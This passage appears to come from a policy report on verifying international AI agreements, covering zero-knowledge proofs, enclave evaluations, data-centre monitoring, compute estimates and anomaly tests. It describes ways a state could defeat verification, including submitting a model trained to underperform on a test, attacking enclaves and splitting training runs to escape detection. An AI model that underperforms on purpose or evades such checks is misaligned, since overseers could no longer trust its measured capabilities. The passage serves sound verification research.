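Zero-knowledge proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the resource requirements that developers of several systems reported.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove, per token | Hardware |
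|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 seconds | Ordinary processors |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.69–0.94 seconds | Ordinary processors |
| A model tested with the zkLLM system | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds | One H100 GPU |

These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they do not show a steady trend. The last figure comes from Attestable, a startup not to be confused with *Attestable Audits*. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup called its results preliminary and limited each sequence to 16,000 tokens. As of 12 August 2026, it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

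Proving time depends heavily on the length of the test. At 0.39 seconds a token, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that used 500 tokens each would take a little over two days to prove on one GPU. The hacking half of the International Network's third joint test allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and proving one full-length attempt would take about 11 days. Proving ten such attempts at each of 200 tasks would take about 62 years of GPU time. Many GPUs could share the work, but the cost would still be far too high for a routine test. At the startup's claimed speed, one attempt would take about 13 hours, but the token limit rules out an attempt that long.

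Leading models are also much larger than those in the table. A model with a trillion weights is more than 30 times the size of the largest one there. Memory can become the limit before proving time does. Xia and colleagues found that a 40-gigabyte GPU had too little memory to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model, but the proof succeeded on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

Rounding causes a further problem, because these proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic while AI chips round fractions. A developer has to convert the model before proving anything about it, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one customers use. The difference may hardly matter for a score of 60%, but a state should still have to show that both versions perform alike.

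### Pilots with government institutes

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for confidential computing, tried an enclave evaluation with Britain's institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used harmless stand-ins, GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, but transferring the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. People spent most of the time agreeing on what the enclave should do, and two rival governments would probably take much longer.

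*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the next pilot, which used real secrets, on 27 August 2026. Google had let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model inside an enclave. The research institute AVERI used questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's government institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

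*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, acknowledges several limitations. Google could not run the model using only open-source code, so nobody outside the company could inspect everything in the enclave. The test ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement, but the testers still had to trust Google to some extent, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. Google called the model "frontier class", but it ran on a single GPU, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many machines. The report gives no scores from either test. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a company and a government institute can work this way, but it does little to show that the method would withstand a determined cheat.

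The US government has started more cautiously. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) states that the work will inform voluntary standards, but doesn't announce a pilot or name a model.

### Checking whole data centres

An agreement between states may need to cover much more than one test. For such agreements, Harack and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that states install special-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and jointly create a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would examine the shared centre's equipment and software, so neither would have to trust a computer that the other controlled. The centre could analyse confidential records from each side and release only the agreed answer, such as whether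 a training run had stayed below a limit.

The proposal allows for pessimistic conditions, including training runs spread over many small data centres. Harack and colleagues judged that in 2025 states could not verify rules on data-centre computing, but that they could after five years of serious effort. They were less hopeful about detailed rules for AI weapons, which would be politically sensitive and hard to check even then.

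*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of checks. It considers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and assumes a state is determined to hide violations.

| Layer | How it would work | What it lacked in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Openly vetted designs that manufacturers had adopted |
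| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Suitable devices and a way to interpret the traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, while trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and defences against faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Evidence of how well they would work |
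| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Evidence of how well they would work |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own information | A way for third parties to check the findings |

States could start almost at once on the three layers that rely on people. According to Baker and colleagues, a cheat could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

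Several imperfect layers can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, at least one of the six would catch it about 98% of the time, and at least one of the three that rely on people would catch it about 88% of the time. But a state that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the figure for those three could be much lower.

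Proving facts about training is further off. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang suggest that a developer commit to its training plan, data and starting weights. During training, the developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results while an auditor's device recorded fingerprints of the traffic between machines. The developer would then rerun steps that the auditor picked at random and prove that they matched the records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning (training by reward) or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

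Others base their plans on methods that already work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps collect evidence and isolated computers check random samples of it. Zero-knowledge proofs are included as a fallback for when they mature. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, wants governments to decide which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check only one claim.

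In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. They divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Inspections and interviews fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps under infrastructure. The researchers present the three approaches as complementary and acknowledge that some methods are more mature. The US and Chinese governments would still need to agree on the arrangements.

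### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a state has two models that score 80% and 50% on a hacking test. If it submits the weaker one, the enclave will correctly sign a score of 50%. Cryptography cannot reveal a model that the state never declared, so the compiling body would still need compute records or informants to look for one. The enclave would also sign a low score from a model that its developer had trained to do badly on the test. Customers' checks would expose a substitute only if the model in use were public, so they would not help with a secret military model.

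An attestation also does not show that the test is good. *AMD SEV-SNP (2026)*, a guide to one company's enclaves, explains that attestation shows which code was loaded but not that the code is correct. If the grading program marks right answers as wrong, the enclave will sign the wrong score. Nor can an enclave undo contamination that happened before the test.

Secret questions could let the evaluator cheat by choosing tasks that suit its own country's models, since nobody else would see them. A commitment reduces this risk. After the test, a third country could draw 20 of the 200 tasks at random, check them against the published fingerprint and judge whether they were fair. The evaluator would probably have to replace those 20 but could keep using the rest.

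### When the suspected cheat owns the machine

Enclaves were designed for customers who distrust a cloud company's software but trust the company not to tamper with the chips. When a state tests a model in its own data centre, other states can't assume that it won't tamper with them. *TEE Anchor (2026)* reports that researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025 that extract secrets from enclaves using a device attached to the machine's memory. The attacks exploit the way current chips encrypt memory, so a full fix needs new hardware. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could sign any score they chose.

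*TEE Anchor* points out that a well-guarded data centre is safer because attackers cannot reach the machines. This helps a company worried about thieves, but it may not help when the suspected cheat is the state, because the guards may work for it. The same problem arises with the evaluator's government if the test runs on its territory. A neutral site or a mutually verified data centre would be better for a test that either side badly wanted to rig.

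Rival states may also distrust the manufacturer. China would have reason to doubt a signature that depended on keys from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all American companies, and the United States would doubt one that depended on a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several kinds of enclave. If an American and a Chinese enclave both signed a score of 60%, each side could rely on the chip it trusted. But using both chips increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in either one could expose both the model and the questions.

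### Secrets in harmless-looking answers

A proof that reveals only one narrow fact can still give away a secret when someone combines that fact with others. Suppose a developer proves only whether a model's score is above a given level. If the monitor can choose the level each time, it can ask about 50, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven answers are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100.

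Ordinary compliance figures can be combined too. Suppose a state declares that a site has 20,000 chips, keeps them 40% busy on average and has spent 90 days on one training run. If a rival knows that each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it can estimate the size of the run:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

Totals can also reveal how much compute individual sites use. If a country's monthly compute falls from 100 units to 88 while one data centre is publicly known to be closed, that site normally uses about 12 units. The timing of messages may also leak information, even if nobody can read them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the pattern of communication between chips in a large cluster could reveal how a company's system works.

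States could limit the damage by agreeing in advance on every question, the thresholds and how often anyone may ask. They could also report at fixed times and round their figures to protect secrets, but rounding can also hide cheating. If a country reports its compute to the nearest 10 units, an undeclared training run of 4 units may not change the published figure.

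## Comparing independent sources and looking for statistical anomalies

Even if rounding hides an undeclared training run in a national total, the run still needs chips, a building and electricity. Somebody sold the chips, a customs office may have recorded them, and the building gives off a lot of heat. Outsiders can use these traces to estimate a country's compute without its help, then compare their estimate with the official figure. They can also search official figures for patterns that rarely appear in honestly reported data.

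### Checking a national compute total

China is a useful test case because it publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning compute suited to AI. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which summarises a report by China's National Data Administration, reports that the total had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Most outside estimates use a different unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

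The conversion depends on how precise the calculations are. An H100 manages about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an earlier official total in 16-bit calculations. If the later total uses the same measure, it comes to

1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could have obtained by any route.

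| Route | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and add up to about 1.8 million, close to the official 1.6 million. That is mildly reassuring, but the agreement could be a coincidence. If the official total leaves out smuggled chips, it should be compared with 1.4 million. If officials counted 8-bit calculations, the official total is only 0.8 million, less than half the outside estimate. A compiling body would have to ask what unit and scope the officials used before it could say whether the figures agree.

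### How outsiders build an estimate

Chip sales are a good place to start because few companies make advanced AI chips and most publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses Nvidia's revenue and the likely price of each chip model to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia has shipped. A company that earns $30 billion from chips priced at $30,000 each has sold 1 million, but if the true price was $25,000, it has sold 1.2 million. Epoch AI then compared its estimates with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of one generation and 3 million of the next by October 2025.

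Sales records also help to show who owns the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The number of untraced chips puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though a very high one.

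Customs records can be cross-checked because the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. This could have happened without either government falsifying its data, because an exporter could have given Malaysian officials a false description or destination. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, for example if servers went through Hong Kong and the two countries recorded the route differently.

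Counting chips on site can reveal a similar gap. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it in court.

Satellite images show where chips might be working. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres uses the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers count the cooling units, use each unit's size and number of fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, and then calculate how much power the computers use. If a site has 40 units that can each remove 2 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the computers produce 90% of that heat, the computers use about 72 MW. Dividing this by the power that each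 chip and its share of the equipment needs gives the number of chips.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if they estimate 72 MW, the true value would usually be between 51 and 101 MW. Misidentifying equipment causes much bigger errors. They first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

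Comparing several sources for the same building can expose a mistake like that. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. They put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Sites in countries that do not publish permits or company reports will usually have fewer sources, so the error range is likely to be widest where the government is most secretive.

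Outsiders can still learn a lot about a data centre, as a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows. Epoch AI counted the site's cooling towers and inferred that buildings were in use from water vapour, parked cars and the blur of moving fans. *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the site used 170 MW and held the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. The estimate is not fully independent of Chinese sources, because it assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which is the rate reported for the surrounding district.

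Electricity use is a better check on one site than on a whole country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that satellites can see the transmission lines. At 1 to 2 kilowatts each, 1.6 million H100-equivalents would use 1.6 to 3.2 gigawatts. China's average electricity consumption is over 1,000 gigawatts, so a false compute total would not be noticeable in national statistics.

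Employees can provide information that the other sources cannot, such as who is using the chips and for what. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for verifying many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' staff and records could also expose an undeclared site. But a small site has fewer employees and suppliers who could reveal it.

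### Smuggled, rented and scattered compute

Epoch AI estimated that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Much of the rest is probably at smaller sites that nobody is hiding. A Federal Reserve (2026) note sensibly treats the available figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and training spread across several sites each leave further gaps in the data.

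Smuggled chips are missing from sales and customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, and gives about 700,000.

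The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Finding 150,000 smuggled chips would imply a total of 1.5 million if investigators usually detect 10% of them, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and under 190,000 if they detect 80%. A single case can also change an estimate, as when ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of chips.

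Public records can prove that smuggling happens without showing how much of it there is. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. It also found 50 suspicious shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The value of these shipments is less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

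**Rented foreign compute** is in one country while its users are in another. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. Malaysia said it was checking the reports. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute abroad, so hiding this use need not involve a crime. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

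Published estimates of China's share of world AI compute vary almost threefold, largely because they count different things. A shared system would have to decide whether a rented chip counts toward its host's total or its user's.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Leading chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI) | Just over 5% |
| Chips that customs and production data place in China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | About 10% |
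| All compute that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | About 14% |

A government could cite the first figure to look weak or the last to look strong without lying in either case.

**Spread-out training** hides a large run by splitting it among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s. At a single site, these would use about 130 MW and be easy to spot. Split among 20 sites, each group of 5,000 would use about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. The government could report every site accurately in its national compute total and still keep the run secret.

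Satellites don't work well for finding data centres as small as 6 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that. This is mostly because a 10 MW site needs cooling towers that look odd on a small building, while a 1 MW site uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with only 100 chips can fit in a shipping container. The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

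Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make advanced chips. They have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates, which assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tracking new chips also would not find those that have already disappeared.

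### Night lights and economic growth

Economists began comparing official figures with satellite images long before AI researchers did. Growing economies usually give off more light at night, and a finance ministry cannot easily alter what a satellite records. In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared changes in night lights with official growth in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, more autocratic governments reported more economic growth. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 3% would be reported as about 4%.

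The difference could have an innocent cause, since autocracies might have different industries or spend more on things that add to output without giving off light. Martínez tried to rule this out by allowing for many differences between countries. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, and it appeared only in the parts of GDP that depend heavily on government information. This pattern is harder to explain by industry alone, which makes exaggeration more likely.

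Critics of night-lights research also have good arguments. The older satellites blurred light across neighbouring areas and could not distinguish bright city centres from very bright ones. The economist John Gibson and colleagues found that these images track changes over time much less well than differences between places, and Martínez's argument depends on changes over time. Adjusting for known differences between countries also does not remove the effects of unknown ones.

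Even if 35% is right on average, it can't be applied with confidence to any one government. Some autocracies may report honestly, and Greece was a democracy when it understated its deficit. A body compiling the figures could use night lights to choose which ones to examine first, but it should not reduce every autocracy's reported growth by a quarter.

Compute is easier to check against independent sources than GDP, because the number of chips has a fairly direct physical relationship to power use and heat. AI test scores have no such relationship, so they can't be checked by satellite.

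### A banned gas in the air

Measurements of CFC-11 gave a much clearer result. Factories once used this gas to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone layer, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. They then reported almost no production. The amount in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily while old foam and refrigerators released what they still contained.

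In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by roughly 25%, or about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Old equipment was unlikely to explain such a rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again. Their measurements suggested a source in eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

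Other evidence pointed to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam companies there, and 18 of them told its investigators that they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from many other parts of the world, so the source of the rest remained uncertain.

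China increased inspections and enforcement, and the production behind the rise in emissions largely stopped. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions of the gas had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise.

The air samples showed that the world's production reports were incomplete, but not that the Chinese government knew. The factories were breaking Chinese law, and officials might have missed them or ignored them. A similar discrepancy in AI, such as a large data centre missing from a national list, would also leave it unclear who was responsible for hiding the information.

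### When a body may act on unofficial reports

Outside evidence helps little if the body compiling the data may consider only what governments submit. The International Health Regulations of 2005 remove this restriction for disease outbreaks. Countries adopted them after the SARS epidemic of 2003, which China had been slow to report.

Under the regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) may consider reports from sources other than governments, such as doctors or newspapers. It must assess each report and ask the country concerned to verify it before acting on it. The country must give a first reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. If the country refuses the WHO's offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries if the danger is great enough. The WHO may keep a source's identity confidential only with good reason.

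The WHO used this process at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 it picked up public reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the next day it asked China for information. Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. The rule let the WHO ask for information before it had a formal notification, but gave it no power to force a complete answer or punish a late one.

A shared AI monitoring system could follow the same sequence. If a newspaper reported that a faulty AI tool had harmed patients, the compiling body would ask the government to verify the report, allow a fixed time for a reply, and then publish the report marked as confirmed, disputed or unanswered. The government should have a chance to reply because an unofficial report may be mistaken or planted by a rival. A day is long enough to acknowledge an AI incident but probably too short to explain a discrepancy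 in a compute total.

### How much several sources add

Suppose three checks each miss 40% of false reports. If they fail independently of each other, the chance that all three miss the same false report is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

But checks often fail together. A country that trains its models in rented foreign data centres defeats satellite images of its territory, its domestic power records and its customs figures at the same time. Suppose a shared cause like this blinds all three checks in 20% of cases, while each check still misses 40% overall. In the other 80% of cases, each check must then miss 25%, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. The chance that all three miss is

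0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

The combined miss rate is more than three times as high, although no single check has become worse. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot bring the rate below 20%. An independent check of a different kind, such as reports from employees, would lower it to about 8.5%, even if that check also missed 40%.

Estimates that share assumptions can share errors. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk started its own total from that figure, and Epoch AI used the think tank's assumptions about sellers for half of its estimate. The three results are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent estimates would be. If journalists overestimated how many chips a typical seller sells, all three results would probably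 be too high.

### Jumps, digits and reworded questions

An anomaly test can be run on the official figures alone. The aim is to find something that honest reporting would rarely produce, such as a sudden jump. In August 2025 the head of China's National Data Administration put the country's intelligent computing capacity at 780,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The agency's total for the end of that year was about twice as high. Tao cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC of only 1.04 million petaflops for the same date.

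The increase is about 800,000 H100-equivalents when measured in 16-bit calculations. ChinaTalk estimates that all the AI chips Chinese companies have ever made amount to only slightly more, 904,000. It seems unlikely that China installed so much new compute in a few months, but officials may have started to count older data centres or privately owned chips that the first total left out. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit calculations would also double the total without any new chips. Nobody has shown that either happened, and the jump alone is not evidence of falsification. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the next official figure, from a different ministry, as the equivalent of 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March, a slower rise of 18% in three months.

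A second test examines digits. In many large collections of numbers, more begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share that begins with the digit *d* as

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. Steady growth shows why. A quantity that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to get from 100 to 200, but only about one year to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far more time beginning with 1. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

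Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied this test in 2011 to economic figures that EU governments had reported to Eurostat. Greece's figures deviated furthest from Benford's law of any country using the euro. This was only a limited success for the method because Greece's misreporting was already public. Belgium's figures deviated almost as much, though Belgium had no comparable scandal. Rauch and colleagues presented the test as a way to decide where to look more closely.

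Suppose a country lists the number of AI chips at 200 sites. About 60 of the numbers should begin with 1. If only 40 do, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the gap could have an innocent cause, such as listing only sites with at least 200 chips, which excludes every number from 100 to 199. The test also fails on figures with a narrow range. Scores on an AI benchmark might all lie between 50% and 90%, so none would begin with 1 even if every score were genuine.

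Evaluators can also look for anomalies by rewording benchmark questions, which can expose contamination. If 20 models lose an average of 2 points on the new wording and one loses 12, the evaluator has a reason to look at that model's training data. The larger drop could still have an innocent cause, for example if the new wording is harder for a model trained mostly in another language.

### Why most alarms can be false

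Even a good test produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a compiling body receives 100 reports, 5 of them false. Its test catches 80% of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

- It flags 80% of the 5 false reports, which is 4.
- It also flags 5% of the 95 honest reports, which is about 5.

The body therefore has about 9 flagged reports, of which only 4 are false. If it treated every flag as proof, more than half of its accusations would be wrong, and it would still miss one false report. Someone told only that the test has a "5% false alarm rate" could easily think that a flagged country is 95% likely to be guilty, when the actual figure here is about 46%.

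How often a flag is right depends on how many reports are false. If 20 of the 100 were false, the same test would flag 16 of them and 4 honest ones, so a flag would be right 80% of the time. A compiling body might assume from Martínez's results that autocracies file false reports at this higher rate and democracies at the lower one. It would then treat the same anomaly as strong evidence against one country and as equally likely to be right or wrong for another, based only on how each is governed. It would be fairer to open an inquiry at the same threshold for every country and decide each case on the evidence from that country.

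Combining checks can reduce false alarms, but the result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. For the same 100 reports, the table compares the single test above with three independent checks that each catch 60% of false reports and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones.

| Rule | False reports caught, out of 5 | Honest reports flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag whatever the single test flags | 4.0 | 4.8 |
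| Flag if any of the three checks does | 4.7 | 13.5 |
| Flag only if at least two of the three do | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The second rule suits an easy first step, such as a letter asking for an explanation. The third is better for choosing where to send an expensive audit. Neither works as well if one legitimate event triggers several checks at once. A real building boom, for example, could make a compute total jump and make its digits look unusual in the same year.

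### What a manipulator does next

A government that knows the tests can prepare for them. It can avoid a sudden jump by exaggerating a little every year. Adding 3 percentage points to true growth each year for ten years inflates the final total by about a third, without any single year looking suspicious. The Benford's law test, which catches made-up numbers, is even easier to pass by inflating real ones by a fixed percentage. If a country multiplies the true number of chips at every site by 1.3, the first digits will still follow the law closely, because the law holds whatever unit the numbers are in.

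Physical evidence is expensive to fake, because a state that wanted to exaggerate its compute would need extra buildings, cooling equipment and imports. Hiding compute is cheaper, since a state can use small sites or rent abroad. Outside estimates therefore protect better against exaggeration than against concealment. A state that fears limits on its AI development has more reason to hide compute than to exaggerate it.

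The compiling body can make it harder for countries to prepare for its tests by drawing them at random from a larger set and not announcing which ones it will use that year. But a country cannot defend itself against a test it has never seen, so the body could keep the choice secret only until the figures arrive, then publish the method and calculation along with any question it raises.

When the compiling body finds an anomaly, it should first ask a specific question. For China's compute total, it could ask which precision officials used, which sites they added and what the August figure would be under the December rules. A list of newly counted sites could explain the anomaly, and satellite images of a few of them would help to confirm the list. If officials refused to answer, the body would have grounds to request an audit.

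## Rules for correcting, suspending and removing data or members

When an audit shows that a figure is wrong, the compiling body has to decide what to print instead and whether to penalise the state that supplied the figure. Readers need a warning about an unreliable figure whatever caused the problem, but a penalty is fair only if someone has shown that the state cheated or was seriously careless.

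Removal rules specify in advance when a figure, a country or a member will be excluded because data fail a standard. This makes it harder for the compiling body to invent a standard to exclude an unpopular state, or to waive one for a powerful state.

### From a footnote to expulsion

The table gives one workable set of rules for a shared AI system.

| Response | Evidence that should trigger it | Who decides | Appeal | How the state returns |
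|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote | A missed standard or an unanswered query | Technical staff | The state's reply appears beside the figure | Its next figure meets the standard |
| Correction | An error that the records confirm | Technical staff | Expert panel | At once |
| Outside estimate | Good independent estimates that clearly contradict the official figure | Expert panel | The state can submit its underlying data | Official and outside figures agree again |
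| Removal of one figure | Nobody can reproduce the figure, and the state cannot explain why | Expert panel | A second panel | A new figure passes the same check |
| Removal from the ranking | Too few reliable figures to support a rank | Expert panel | A second panel | Enough figures pass |
| Suspension | Proven manipulation, or refusal of an audit that the state had agreed to | Other members, after the panel reports | Outside arbitrators | The state completes listed repairs and passes an audit |
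| Fine | Proven intent or serious negligence | Other members, after the panel reports | Outside arbitrators | The state pays |
| Expulsion | Further manipulation, or no repairs, after a suspension | A large majority of other members | Outside arbitrators | A new application and a trial period |

The IMF has a detailed procedure for members that supply inaccurate economic data. Under the IMF's *Article VIII, Section 5*, the managing director first asks whether the member could have supplied better data. If it could not, it has broken no obligation, and the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt. If it could have, the managing director gives it at least a month's notice and then reports it to the executive board, which considers the report within 90 days. The board can set a deadline for the member to fix the problem. If the member misses the deadline, the board can censure it and then bar it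 from the IMF's main lending pool. After six more months the IMF can suspend the member's votes, and six months after that it can begin to expel the member.

Under the IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), the managing director should normally send a formal notice about 12 months after staff notice a problem, or sooner if a member has the data and refuses to hand them over. National security laws do not excuse a member. The guidance also includes a sample table for an unnamed country, which shows both official economic growth of 13.1% and the staff's estimate of 7.0%. This is a good model for AI data because readers can compare the two figures.

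A breach can be accidental. Farzan (2025), in *IMF Flags Data Breach in Sri Lanka Reform Program*, reported that Sri Lanka had inadvertently understated its government's overdue bills and that three reviews of its IMF loan missed the error. Sri Lanka supplied corrected data and worked openly with IMF staff, according to Daily Mirror (2025), and the IMF approved the next review.

### School tests that miss the standard

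The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) compares countries by testing 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. A country could raise its score by keeping weak pupils away from the test, so OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) sets numerical limits:

- A country may exclude no more than 5% of eligible pupils.
- At least 85% of the sampled schools must take part, although a country that falls short can use agreed replacement schools.
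- At least 80% of the sampled pupils in those schools must take part.
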